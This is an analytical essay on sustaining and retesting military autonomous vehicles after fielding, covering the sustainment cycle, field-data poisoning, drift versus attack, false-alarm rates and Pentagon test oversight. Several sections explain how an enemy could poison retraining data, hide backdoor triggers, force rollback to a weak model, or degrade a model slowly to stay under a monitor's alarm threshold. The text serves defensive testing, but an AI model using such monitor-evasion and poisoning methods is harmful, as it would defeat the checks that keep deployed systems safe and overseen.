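There are good reasons to be cautious about publishing flaws in autonomous vehicles. People who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell the maker, wait for a repair and then publish. Sinha and colleagues point out that AI systems often contain flaws that nobody can patch, which changes the priorities for disclosure. Publishing a pattern that stops a vehicle could help an enemy for as long as the army uses that model.

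But secrecy also hides mistakes. An outsider found the bug in SABRE because the developers' code was open to inspection, and because Bastian's slides are public, anyone can see that 1/R runs in the wrong direction. If a similar error affects SABER's results, only people with clearances can catch it. A small company that makes a camera for the vehicle may never learn that the red team fooled the camera, and so keep selling it unchanged.

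The results should at least reach some of the people who need them. DARPA hopes that the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation and US Cyber Command will be among the organisations that adopt SABER's methods, and SIGNAL Media adds the National Security Agency. Their testers could use a working attack even if it never became public.

Like the operational test office, DARPA could publish its numbers without the methods. For the ground exercise, it would need to release only the vehicle's average speed with and without attacks, the number of runs, and how much the attackers knew.

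## Monitoring and retesting after fielding

A red-team result describes a vehicle as it was during the exercise. The army may keep that vehicle for ten years, and even an excellent result becomes less relevant as the enemy, the vehicle's missions and its software change.

### Why a passed test expires

Units often use equipment for jobs its designers never planned. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb built to hit buildings. Aircrews later worked out how to use it against moving vehicles. An autonomous system has no crew to work out such a technique or notice that a new task is beyond it, so, according to the guidebook, that work will probably fall to testers. The guidebook also describes a surveillance aircraft that relies on satellite navigation and was designed for a low-intensity conflict, but is then needed in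 a war where the enemy denies it those signals. Its old test results don't cover the new job, even though the aircraft hasn't changed.

Retraining also produces a different model, which can make new errors even if its overall accuracy improves. Suppose the old vision model labelled 950 of 1,000 test images correctly and the retrained one labels 960 correctly. The new model may have corrected 40 of the old errors and made 30 new ones. If all 30 are barricades classified as clear road, the vehicle has become more dangerous. Testers therefore have to compare the two models' results image by image.

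The guidebook also warns that systems that keep learning while in use can suffer "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning replaces nearly all of the original training. A vehicle that spent a summer on open roads without seeing a minefield marker might no longer recognise one.

### The pace of adaptation in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine gives some idea of how quickly an enemy can adapt. Breaking Defense reported, apparently in late 2023, that Ukrainian and NATO experts at an electronic warfare conference thought drone and jamming technology needed upgrading about every eight weeks. Ukraine was then losing an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 drones a month.

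According to a Ukrainian officer's account summarised by Euromaidan Press, one unit flew commercial drones near Donetsk in late 2022 with little interference, and one small Mavic quadcopter survived for six months. After the unit moved to Huliaipole in January 2023, electronic warfare affected three Mavics within two weeks. Some of the difference may come from the new location rather than from Russian progress in electronic warfare. Either way, the unit's results near Donetsk were a poor predictor of its results at Huliaipole.

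Jamming later lost some of its effect. According to *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025), Russia was the first to use small attack drones guided by fibre-optic cable. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, judges that these cables have severely limited electronic warfare against drones and made the drones harder to detect.

Testers have to keep old attacks in their collection while adding new ones, because old methods don't disappear when new ones arrive. The Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian specialist who said in September 2025 that Russia was finishing tests of a cable on another drone, the Molniya, though the cable reduced its range and warhead size. A Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv still saw mostly radio-controlled attack drones, because Russia was short of trained operators.

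The Kyiv Independent and the Australian Army Research Centre both argue that the side that adapts faster has the advantage. That is plausible, but the eight-week figure is an expert estimate about drones and jammers, and there seems to be no comparable figure for attacks on learned models. If those attacks changed as quickly, a programme that took six months to update a model would face three rounds of enemy adaptation before each release.

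### The sustainment cycle

Maintainers can respond to such changes by repeating a cycle of seven steps. An enemy can interfere with each of them.

| Step | What the maintainers do | How an enemy could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Log | Record sensor data, model outputs and operators' commands | Stage misleading scenes for the cameras |
| 2. Detect | Look for unusual inputs, outputs or mission results | Change things slowly, or set off false alarms |
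| 3. Diagnose | Find out whether the cause is a fault, drift or an attack | Make an attack look like bad weather or a broken sensor |
| 4. Contain or revert | Restrict the vehicle or reinstall an earlier model | Force a return to a model with a known weakness |
| 5. Retrain | Label new data and train a new model | Get poisoned field data into the training set |
| 6. Retest | Check the new model against old and new attacks | Keep a backdoor's trigger secret, so that no test includes it |
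| 7. Release | Sign the new model and send it to the fleet | Tamper with the update, or jam the link so that some vehicles miss it |

Logging has to be selective because a camera that records 30 frames a second for ten hours produces more than a million images. A vehicle might keep only the data from the minute before each alarm or operator intervention, but an attack that triggers neither would leave no record. Saving a small random sample as well gives maintainers some chance of finding such an attack later.

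To diagnose a failure, maintainers can replay the saved footage through the previous model. If that model gets the scene right and the current one doesn't, the last update probably caused the failure. Maintainers can also check the digital signature on the installed file to see whether the file has been altered. If every vehicle fails at the same bend in the road, someone should inspect the bend. If only one vehicle fails there, maintainers should inspect its camera first.

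Rolling back to an earlier model is the quickest remedy for a bad update, but the enemy can exploit it. Suppose the enemy captured a vehicle in March and learned how to defeat its model, and the army fielded a replacement in May. If the enemy can make the May model look faulty, the army may reinstall the March model. Maintainers should therefore keep a list of banned versions and test the permitted ones against current attacks. An old model may also fail if the army has since fitted a different camera.

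Designers also have to decide where to store the earlier version of the model. A vehicle that carries it can revert even when the enemy is jamming its radio link, but anyone who captures the vehicle gets both versions.

### Poison in field data

Data from the field is attractive for retraining because it shows the enemy's latest vehicles and tactics. But retraining on it also lets the enemy contribute to the training set, as in the earlier example of lorries under red tarpaulins. This is easier after fielding, because the enemy can watch where the fielded vehicles go instead of guessing which roads the developers will film.

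The way developers choose images can make this worse. Suppose a fleet records a million images in a week and the developers can afford to label 10,000. They will probably pick the strangest ones, because a model learns little from another picture of an empty road. If an enemy stages 50 strange scenes and each appears in one image, those images make up 0.005 percent of the footage. If the developers choose all 50, the staged images make up 0.5 percent of the new training data, a hundred times their share of the footage.

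Automatic labelling adds a second problem. If the current model labels the new footage and mistakes a painted barricade for clear road, the next model will learn to make the same mistake. People should label at least the images on which the sensors disagreed or an operator stepped in.

The US National Security Agency, or NSA (2025), published guidance on AI data security with two other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies consider verification necessary whenever new data or user feedback enters a model. They also recommend cleaning the data before each round of training and keeping it in a signed database that only allows additions. If the database fails its certificate check just before training, they advise developers to abort the training and audit the whole database.

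Like provenance records, these measures would miss a staged scene. The NSA also recommends removing statistically unusual data points. With field data, that could remove images of the enemy's new camouflage along with the poisoned ones, and the camouflage may be the reason for retraining. Setting unusual images aside for a person to inspect would be safer than deleting them automatically.

In May 2025, the NSA also suggested adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples. That advice looks weaker now, because the language-model study by Souly and colleagues found five months later that extra clean text gave little protection. Vision models may behave differently, but developers shouldn't rely on dilution without testing it.

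A red team can test the checks directly by planting harmless, marked scenes on a route and counting how many reach the training set. If it plants 20 and the checks stop 12, an enemy could expect to get about 40 percent of similar scenes through.

### Telling drift from attack

Data drift is a change in a model's inputs that makes them differ from its training data. It can happen when leaves fall, mud covers the lens, or the enemy buys new lorries. Maintainers treat drift by collecting the new data and retraining on it. If the cause is poisoning, retraining would put the poison into the next model. But if they mistake drift for an attack and discard the data, the model stays out of date.

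The NSA says that gradual change is more likely to be drift and that abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. This rule is a reasonable first guess for an office network, but the agency's own examples of drift show its limits. One is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would change the numbers overnight. Another is a new type of malware, which is an attacker's work. For a military vehicle, the first snowfall or a move to another front would also cause an abrupt change without any attack.

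An attacker can also evade monitoring by degrading the system slowly. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the share of obstacles detected falls by more than 3 percentage points from one week to the next. An enemy who lowers the share by 1 point a week can bring it from 95 to 75 percent in 20 weeks without setting off the alarm. A monitor that compared each week with the original test result would raise the alarm in the fourth week. However, it would probably also raise a false alarm every winter, so maintainers need both comparisons and a separate baseline for each season.

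This example assumes somebody knows the true number of obstacles. In the field, nobody labels the images as they arrive, so monitors have to use indirect signs. They can track how confident the model is, how often the camera and radar disagree, or how often an operator intervenes. Confidence is a poor sign of evasion, since an attacked model can be very confident in a wrong answer. Disagreement between sensors is a better sign unless the attack fools both.

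Monitors can also compare the features the network calculates from new images with those from its training images. This can reveal a change of season or a dirty lens, but it may miss a rare attack. If an adversarial board appears in 20 of 100,000 images, it will hardly change the weekly average, even if it stops a convoy. Maintainers should therefore examine each failed mission as well as watching the averages.

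### When most alarms are false

Like a backdoor scanner, even a very accurate attack detector will mostly raise false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the hours without one. An enemy attacks in one mission hour out of every 1,000. Over 100,000 mission hours:

- The enemy attacks in 100 hours, and the detector catches 99 of these attacks.
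- The other 99,900 hours are free of attacks, and the detector raises a false alarm in 999 of them.
- The detector has raised 1,098 alarms, of which 99 are real, so it is right in about 9 percent of its alarms.

In general, if b is the share of hours with an attack, d the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f the false alarm rate:

share of alarms that are real = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

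Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching every attack. Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 9.0 to 9.1 percent. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, about half of the alarms would be real.

A second detector of the same quality would help even more if its errors were independent of the first one's. When both raised an alarm, the alarm would be correct about 91 percent of the time, and together they would still catch 98 percent of attacks. But one cloud of dust could disturb both, so testers should measure how often the detectors raise false alarms together.

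The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on where the system is operating. If the enemy attacks in one hour out of ten, about 92 percent of the original detector's alarms are correct. A convoy near the front should therefore respond to an alarm differently from one far behind it. A contractor's claim that a detector is "99 percent accurate" does not give either convoy's commander enough information to decide how to respond.

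The base rate matters most when an alarm automatically triggers a fallback, as it can in runtime assurance. A fleet of 50 supply vehicles that each drive ten hours a day would have about five false alarms a day and one real attack every two days. If every alarm stopped a vehicle, there would be ten needless stops for each justified one. That is worthwhile only if ignoring a real attack would do more than ten times as much harm as a needless stop. It probably would if the vehicle might hit someone, but not if the worst outcome is a late delivery.

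An enemy can also trigger the fallback deliberately. Suppose a short burst of jamming stops a vehicle and an operator needs nine minutes to clear it to continue. Seven bursts along the 20-kilometre route would delay the delivery by 63 minutes, more than the 60 minutes allowed by the earlier example requirement. A more accurate detector wouldn't solve the problem, because these alarms are in a sense correct: the enemy is jamming the vehicle.

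A graded response is harder to exploit. After one alarm, the vehicle could slow down, compare its sensors and mark the recorded data as unfit for training until someone checks it. It would stop only if a second sign confirmed the danger or it could no longer establish that the road was clear.

### Duties after fielding

Manual 5000.101 extends operational and live fire testing into operations and sustainment. The Department of Defense gives programme managers and testers several duties but leaves most of the details to them.

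| Duty | Where it falls | What the manual leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Set criteria that trigger new tests and reports after fielding | Programme manager | The criteria |
| Reduce the risk that data met in operations will harm the model's behaviour | Programme manager | How to check the data |
| Monitor for changes in design or environment that may require more testing | Test strategy | How often to look |
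| List the measures to evaluate again as sensors, data and threats change | Test strategy | How far a result may fall |
| State when and how often models are trained, and identify the regression tests needed | Test plans | The size of those tests |
| Support alerts, disengagement, and reversion to an earlier version or safer mode | Test organisations | How quickly they must work |
| Enable "timely detection of data drift" | Test organisations | What counts as timely |

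The duty to set triggers is potentially the strongest, because it makes programmes plan for retesting. But a programme manager could comply with a trigger that almost never applies, such as "a major redesign". More useful triggers for the supply vehicle might be:

- any change to a learned model's parameters
- a new sensor, or an old one in a new position
- the loss of a vehicle to the enemy
- twice as many disagreements between the camera and the lidar as in the last test
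- a confirmed attack of a kind that no test has included

The manual directs testers to look for drift, but doesn't explicitly require them to detect attacks on a fielded system or distinguish attacks from drift. A monitoring plan could meet the manual's requirements and still lead testers to treat every poisoned image as a sign that the model needs more field data.

The manual excludes generative AI, but a companion manual on software testing, the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.96* (2024), covers software embedded in the department's systems generally, so it should apply to a vehicle with a language-model planner. Under the companion manual, software undergoes regression testing at three successive stages before deployment, and operators monitor the system in use. Testers must confirm that any rollback procedure is present and works efficiently.

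The software manual also covers the last step of the cycle by requiring tests of the "software factory", the tools and computers that build and release the software, against realistic threats. The manual is weaker on regression testing, which it describes as protecting capabilities that developers have already completed. A team could confirm that the vehicle still finds its way to the supply point without checking whether it still resists last year's printed boards.

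The advisory guidebook on autonomous systems says that future autonomous systems will probably need "post-acceptance testing", meaning tests in realistic conditions after the military has accepted the systems. Its reasons are that complete testing beforehand is often impossible and that many serious failures are very rare. For example, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 hours has a 3 percent chance of appearing in a 300-hour test. The fleet of 50 supply vehicles would encounter it about every 20 days.

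The guidebook recommends continuous monitoring, regular trials in difficult scenarios, and dedicated red teams that try to exploit the fielded system. It says this takes staff and money, may disrupt operations, and creates sensitive data that needs protection. It doesn't suggest how often a red team should attack or which vehicles it should use. Its only reference for further information is a glossary entry on post-implementation reviews. According to its pages on continuous testing, current policy doesn't always support the practice, and contracts may not provide for it.

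### How much to test again

A full retest after every change would be safe but impossible to sustain, especially under the Pentagon's 30-day goal for new AI models. Testers need a way to match the test to the change. For the supply vehicle, it might look like this:

| Change | Test |
|---|---|
| New colours on the operator's map, in software isolated from the driving functions | Ordinary software checks only |
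| Retrained vision model with the same cameras | Regression test with all earlier attacks, new attacks designed against the new model, and a short field trial |
| New enemy tactic, vehicle unchanged | A test of that tactic |
| New camera or lidar | Full retest of perception and of attacks on sensors |
| New braking monitor | Full retest of braking and fallback |
| New climate or mission | Operational test in the new conditions |
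| New language-model planner | Full retest of decision-making, including false instructions |

Most of the regression test for a retrained vision model can run on a computer. If testers have photographs of 40 boards from earlier trials, for example, they can run the old and new models on all of them overnight. Any boards that affect the two models differently can then go to the range, along with a few that don't.

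The Department of Defense (2010) guidelines for information and business systems set out three levels of operational testing, based on how likely a failure was and how much harm it would do. The same approach could work for AI-enabled systems if testers also graded each change by what an attacker could do with it.

The US Navy's Project AMMO has shown that military AI can be updated quickly. The Navy worked with the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, to retrain the models that underwater drones use to recognise targets such as mines. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the Navy used the new tools in an exercise in autumn 2023. The time needed to update a model fell by 97 percent, from six months to a few days. According to Verdict, a Navy programme officer said the new models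 "were trained against an expanded threat environment".

The project covers several steps of the sustainment cycle. One supplier, Fiddler AI, says its software monitors the drones' image data for drift and helps engineers find the causes of problems. gCaptain reports that the Navy can send new models to the drones remotely when they surface, without taking them out of the water. Sailors also review the images before clearing a shipping lane, so they can catch some of the model's mistakes and could supply correct labels for retraining. A self-driving supply vehicle has no such reviewer. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (April 2025) reported a further award to Domino Data Lab, the company leading the AI work.

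Project AMMO is good evidence that a military service can retrain and deploy a model in less than the eight weeks that the experts on Ukraine described, but it is much weaker evidence about security. The 97 percent figure measures how quickly the Navy updates its models, not whether the new ones miss fewer mines or resist deception. An enemy could lay decoys that cause the next model to miss a real type of mine, and a fast update would spread that error through the fleet within days.

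## Authority and staff to enforce testing

A full retest can delay a vehicle for weeks, so a programme manager who is already behind schedule has good reason to skip it. Whether anyone can stop the manager depends on who wrote the requirement and whether enough testers are left to check.

### Laws, policies and advice

The Pentagon has to obey a law until Congress changes it. Directives, instructions and manuals also bind its staff, but its leaders can rewrite or waive them. Guidebooks are only advice.

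| Requirement | Status | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| The operational test office, DOT&E, approves the test plans of the largest programmes and reports on the results before full production | Law | Congress |
| Operational testing can't consist only of simulation and analysis | Law | Congress |
| Major systems undergo live fire testing | Law | The Secretary, by certifying to Congress that full testing would be unreasonably expensive and impractical |
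| Live fire tests of AI-enabled systems include attacks on the AI (Manual 5000.101) | Binding policy | Pentagon leaders |
| Tests show that autonomous weapons work against adaptive adversaries (Directive 3000.09) | Binding policy | Pentagon leaders |
| Testers probe a system with diverse attacks (2025 guidebook) | Advice | The programme manager |

The main testing laws don't appear to mention attacks on AI. The requirement to test against them comes from the manual, which the Pentagon can change without asking Congress. The live fire law concerns systems that protect their users in combat, so it may not cover a supply vehicle with nobody on board.

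DOT&E must report before the decision on full production, but senior officials can buy the weapon even if the report is unfavourable. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* therefore slightly overstates the office's power in saying that no weapon can enter full production without its approval. DOT&E's real power to delay a programme comes earlier, when it can refuse to approve the test plan. The senior officials who review autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 can also refuse to approve fielding.

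### How the purchasing route changes oversight

DOT&E's legal duties depend partly on price. They cover programmes that cost more than $525 million to develop, in 2020 dollars, or more than $3 billion to buy, according to Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025). If the supply vehicle costs $200,000, the army could buy 15,000 of them before reaching the second threshold. Cheap drones and robots are therefore likely to fall below both thresholds, however much a unit depends on them. DOT&E can add cheaper programmes to its oversight list at its own discretion.

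DOT&E's formal mandate does not cover the middle tier acquisition pathway, a way of buying systems that lets the military services prototype or field equipment quickly by skipping some traditional steps. In February 2026, the office's oversight list included only 15 of about 110 middle tier efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of them.

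A middle-tier programme still has to follow Pentagon manuals, and the service's own testers test it. But if it is not on DOT&E's list, it is possible that nobody outside the service will check whether the attacks in the test plan are adequate.

ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* describes a binding instruction of September 2026 that calls for programmes to use a separate pathway for software. The instruction connects operational evaluation to the automated systems that build and release software. This could make regression tests more frequent, but it doesn't replace trials on a range.

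### The May 2025 order

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff and drop work the law did not require. Sources count the staff differently. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 people before the order, including 82 civilians, and 46 afterwards (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader). CBS News counted 118 civilians before the cut. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, which draws on a later audit, gives 126 civilian posts, 106 filled.

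Some of the difference comes from counting authorised posts instead of people. The target was 30 civilians in all three sources, so the planned civilian cut was between 63 and 76 percent. The number of posts had recovered to 45 by September 2025.

The order also ended contractor support within seven days. The main contractor was the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that supplied much of the office's technical expertise and managed its test data. The office had cost about $377 million, and Hegseth expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

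Hegseth's stated reason was that an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. Anonymous sources told Defense News that senior officials were also angry about DOT&E's decision to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence project. Nobody has confirmed this publicly, but both explanations could be true.

The cuts fell unevenly across DOT&E. The office lost the directorate that handled policy and emerging technologies, presumably including AI. It gained new units for cyber and space, and staffed them faster than most of the rest of the office. It also lost its senior civilian deputies, who ranked roughly level with two-star generals, and a mid-ranking official will probably find it harder to tell a general that a test was too easy.

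### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the effects a year later in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, and concluded that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of DOT&E's oversight. The officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They also lost access to the contractor's data for about two months and had less secure space for classified work. Military Times reports that they also pointed to gaps in electronic warfare expertise, which is worrying because jamming is the best-documented attack on drones in combat.

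DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some removals were routine, such as when testing had finished or the Pentagon had cancelled the programme. But the staff shrank faster. Before the order, the office had about 2.5 programmes for each filled civilian post. With 45 posts and 173 programmes, it had about 3.8. This ratio is a crude measure because it counts administrative staff and leaves out military staff and contractors.

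The evidence about consequences is weaker. GAO reported a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults, but no case in which this had happened. Much of its evidence came from interviews with DOT&E staff, who have an interest in a larger office. However, the lack of reported cases doesn't rule out undetected faults, because an audit one year later won't reveal a backdoor that nobody has looked for.

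The officers also feared that the services could use the middle tier pathway to avoid operational and live fire testing. GAO did not report that any service had done so. It made no formal recommendations, but in its letter to Congress it asked whether the law should explicitly require oversight of middle tier programmes. That change would do more to bring cheap autonomous systems under oversight than restoring DOT&E's old staff, because a larger office could still leave them off its oversight list.

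### Responses from Congress and the Pentagon

Congress reacted before GAO finished. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties. Lawmakers also directed the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing. The office had not reported by May 2026.

In their letter of 12 August about DOT&E's missing reports, Senator Warren and Representative Norcross also urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts. The letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), contains 26 questions, including whether defence companies helped decide which programmes left the oversight list. They also pointed out that the Pentagon had not acted on any of the 13 recommendations in an earlier GAO report from December 2025, which found that policy for the main pathways largely did not provide for involving testers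 early. They asked for answers by 26 August, but there seems to have been no public reply. DOT&E told GAO in June that it was analysing its own workforce and workload.

The House's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would set up a programme to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, including those that arise in testing, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. If a red team fooled one vehicle's camera, the makers of other vehicles with the same camera might hear about it. The House passed the bill in July. In mid-September, according to POGO, the Senate had not yet debated its own version on the floor, and negotiations between the chambers were about to begin.

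The Pentagon is reorganising the testing of autonomous systems. On 30 September, Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a military command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* names a new portfolio office as the body to watch for developmental testing and a joint task force as the one to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate committee's bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational testing.

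The task force would probably know what soldiers need better than a distant office does. But it would also be judging whether a drone was ready while under pressure to deploy it. DOT&E would keep its legal duties for the largest programmes, so the risk of a conflict of interest is greatest for cheaper programmes.

### Testing as a "blocker"

The Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" it wants to eliminate, along with obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring. The strategy sets up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Hegseth said in a speech that month that the department would treat such barriers as "operational risks", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

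The board can't cancel DOT&E's legal duties, but the strategy's wording apparently allows it to waive the manual's requirement to attack the AI in live fire tests. It is unclear whether the board has waived any adversarial testing, and the strategy doesn't require it to publish its decisions. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering runs the board and also oversees the developmental test office, so the same official is responsible for both improving tests and removing them.

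The strategy aims to deploy new AI models within 30 days of their public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying them, which leaves little time for testing. In the earlier example, engineers spend ten working days designing printed boards, and the range trial then needs 200 approaches, which would take about six working days at 15 minutes each. A similar test of misleading signs against a new language-model planner would take 16 of the roughly 21 working days available. Several teams could test different attacks at the same time, and suppliers could give testers a model before its public release, but the Pentagon would have to arrange both in advance.

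The department's AI goals now extend beyond office software. In May 2026, it announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

The strategy also measures success in ways that favour speed. It calls for monthly reports on how quickly projects deploy AI and ties future funding mainly to how much people use a system and how it affects the mission. It does not measure how well a system resists attack. A programme manager who delays a release to repair a weakness would therefore look worse on deployment speed and gain nothing on use or mission effect until an enemy attacked.

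Parts of the strategy could still help testers. One project is meant to find new ways of fighting "with and against AI-enabled capabilities", and another to speed up simulation. The department also wants to send out updates faster than an enemy can adapt, which is a sensible aim for resilience if the updates are safe.

### The June 2026 directive

However, President Trump's directive on AI in national security, NSPM-11, requires "rigorous" testing of AI across the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to protect the reliability and security of their systems. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can, without the government's approval, disable or alter an AI system that troops depend on. A presidential order outranks a Pentagon strategy, so the Barrier Removal Board presumably can't use its powers to abolish AI testing altogether.

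But the directive does not define "rigorous." It sets no minimum number of attacks and gives no test office the power to stop a release. The standard test methods it requires could fill this gap if the agencies make them mandatory. The directive also requires officials to plan an AI test range, but only if Congress provides the money.

Commentators disagree about whether the directive favors speed or caution. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a decisive move to put speed of adoption first. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the directive and an executive order on AI security as signs of a more cautious approach. Both readings have support in the directive's text, which demands rigorous testing but also gives officials 120 days to rewrite purchasing procedures so that agencies can adopt new models rapidly. For testers, the later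 rules on methods and purchasing will matter more than the directive's general language.

### Whether independent testing is worth the delay

Supporters of faster approval argue that soldiers die while a useful system waits. Hegseth said in November 2025 that the Pentagon meant to accept more risk in acquisition to reduce risk in operations. Supporters can also point out that the services' own test teams already do most of the testing, and that a second layer of review takes time.

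Suppose the army loses two soldiers a month driving supply lorries, and the autonomous vehicle would prevent those deaths. Three extra months of testing would lead to six deaths. If the tests have a 20 percent chance of finding a serious weakness that the developers can fix, they are worth the delay only if that weakness would have caused more than 30 deaths. An ordinary mechanical fault probably wouldn't cause that many, because it shows up in one vehicle at a time and can be repaired. But an enemy who found a weakness in a model that the whole fleet shares could halt every convoy on the day of a major battle.

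A September 2026 memorandum on defences against drones offers a less drastic way to save time. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Approving officials must accept relevant test results from other services, and can give temporary approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk. This avoids duplicate work while keeping the original test. A service that uses another's test report should still check which attacks it covers and when the test took place.

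The argument for independent testing is that people who build or buy a weapon tend to miss its faults. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed in tests. Those cases are old, and they are better evidence of the weaknesses of testing before DOT&E existed than of what the office has achieved since. Machine learning provides more recent evidence that is also more relevant to attacks on AI. Outside researchers have repeatedly broken defences that the developers had already tried to attack themselves.

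Service testers are more independent than those developers were because they don't work for the programme office, but they still belong to the service that wants the weapon. An outside review of the test plan is a check on this. It adds much less delay than repeating the whole trial, since it can happen while engineers are still building the vehicle.

There is also little evidence that reorganising the test offices makes testing faster. The Defense Science Board (2024) compared the existing structure with two reorganisations, one of which merged DOT&E into the Pentagon's research office. It found that neither reorganisation was likely to speed up testing and recommended keeping the existing structure. The board did not study a large staff cut, and GAO acknowledges that the 2025 changes streamlined some processes. Even so, the board's study gives more support to starting tests earlier than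 to weakening the office that reviews them.

The right amount of human review probably depends on how often a system changes. The board thought existing methods were generally adequate for software that recognises major military vehicles, because those vehicles and the sensors change slowly. It wanted automated tests, with a person reviewing the overall results, for jammers that protect against roadside bombs, because an enemy may force an update within days or hours. Electronic warfare systems that adapt during a battle leave no time for review, so testers have to check the systems' built-in limits beforehand.

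### Ranges, staff and tools

Even mandatory testing requires facilities. The Defense Science Board found about $6.5 billion of unfunded construction projects at the Pentagon's main test ranges and facilities. At the recent spending rate of roughly $100 million a year, clearing the backlog would take about 65 years.

Simulation can replace only some of this testing. The board estimated that simulating how well the aircraft carrier USS Gerald R. Ford withstood underwater explosions would have cost about three times as much as the physical test, so the Navy set off real explosions. Simulators also need accurate models of the enemy. According to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, rival powers are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can produce validated, detailed models of them, and recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes had only two validated threat models for operational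 testing. DOT&E wants a credible simulated range for autonomous systems that can include their real hardware and software.

Skilled people are at least as scarce. The board reported trouble hiring and keeping testers, and noted that those who operate and maintain the ranges couldn't earn the professional credentials open to other test staff. The Pentagon's acquisition university was still developing a course on testing AI. The Pentagon then eliminated about 78,000 civilian posts in 2025, roughly a tenth of its civilian workforce, without assessing the effects (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*). It is unclear how many of those posts belonged to testers. DOT&E plans to study what expertise the test workforce has lost.

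As a rough estimate, if the Pentagon had 100 AI-enabled systems and each needed three weeks of adversarial testing a year, it would need seven red teams, each able to test 15 systems in a 45-week working year. If developers updated every system four times a year and each update needed the same three-week test, it would need 27 teams. Smaller retests for minor updates would reduce that number.

Shared tools would let each team do more. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, including models of the enemy, so that each programme doesn't have to build its own. An error in a shared enemy model would affect every programme that used it, but more people would also be looking for errors. CNAS also wants contracts to require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, because testers can't attack a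 learned component they don't know about.

CNAS also proposes changing the safety rules for tests. Many of those rules protect a crew, and an autonomous supply vehicle doesn't have one. If people were kept off the course, testers could jam the vehicle at full speed and let it crash, which a safety officer would not allow with a driver inside.
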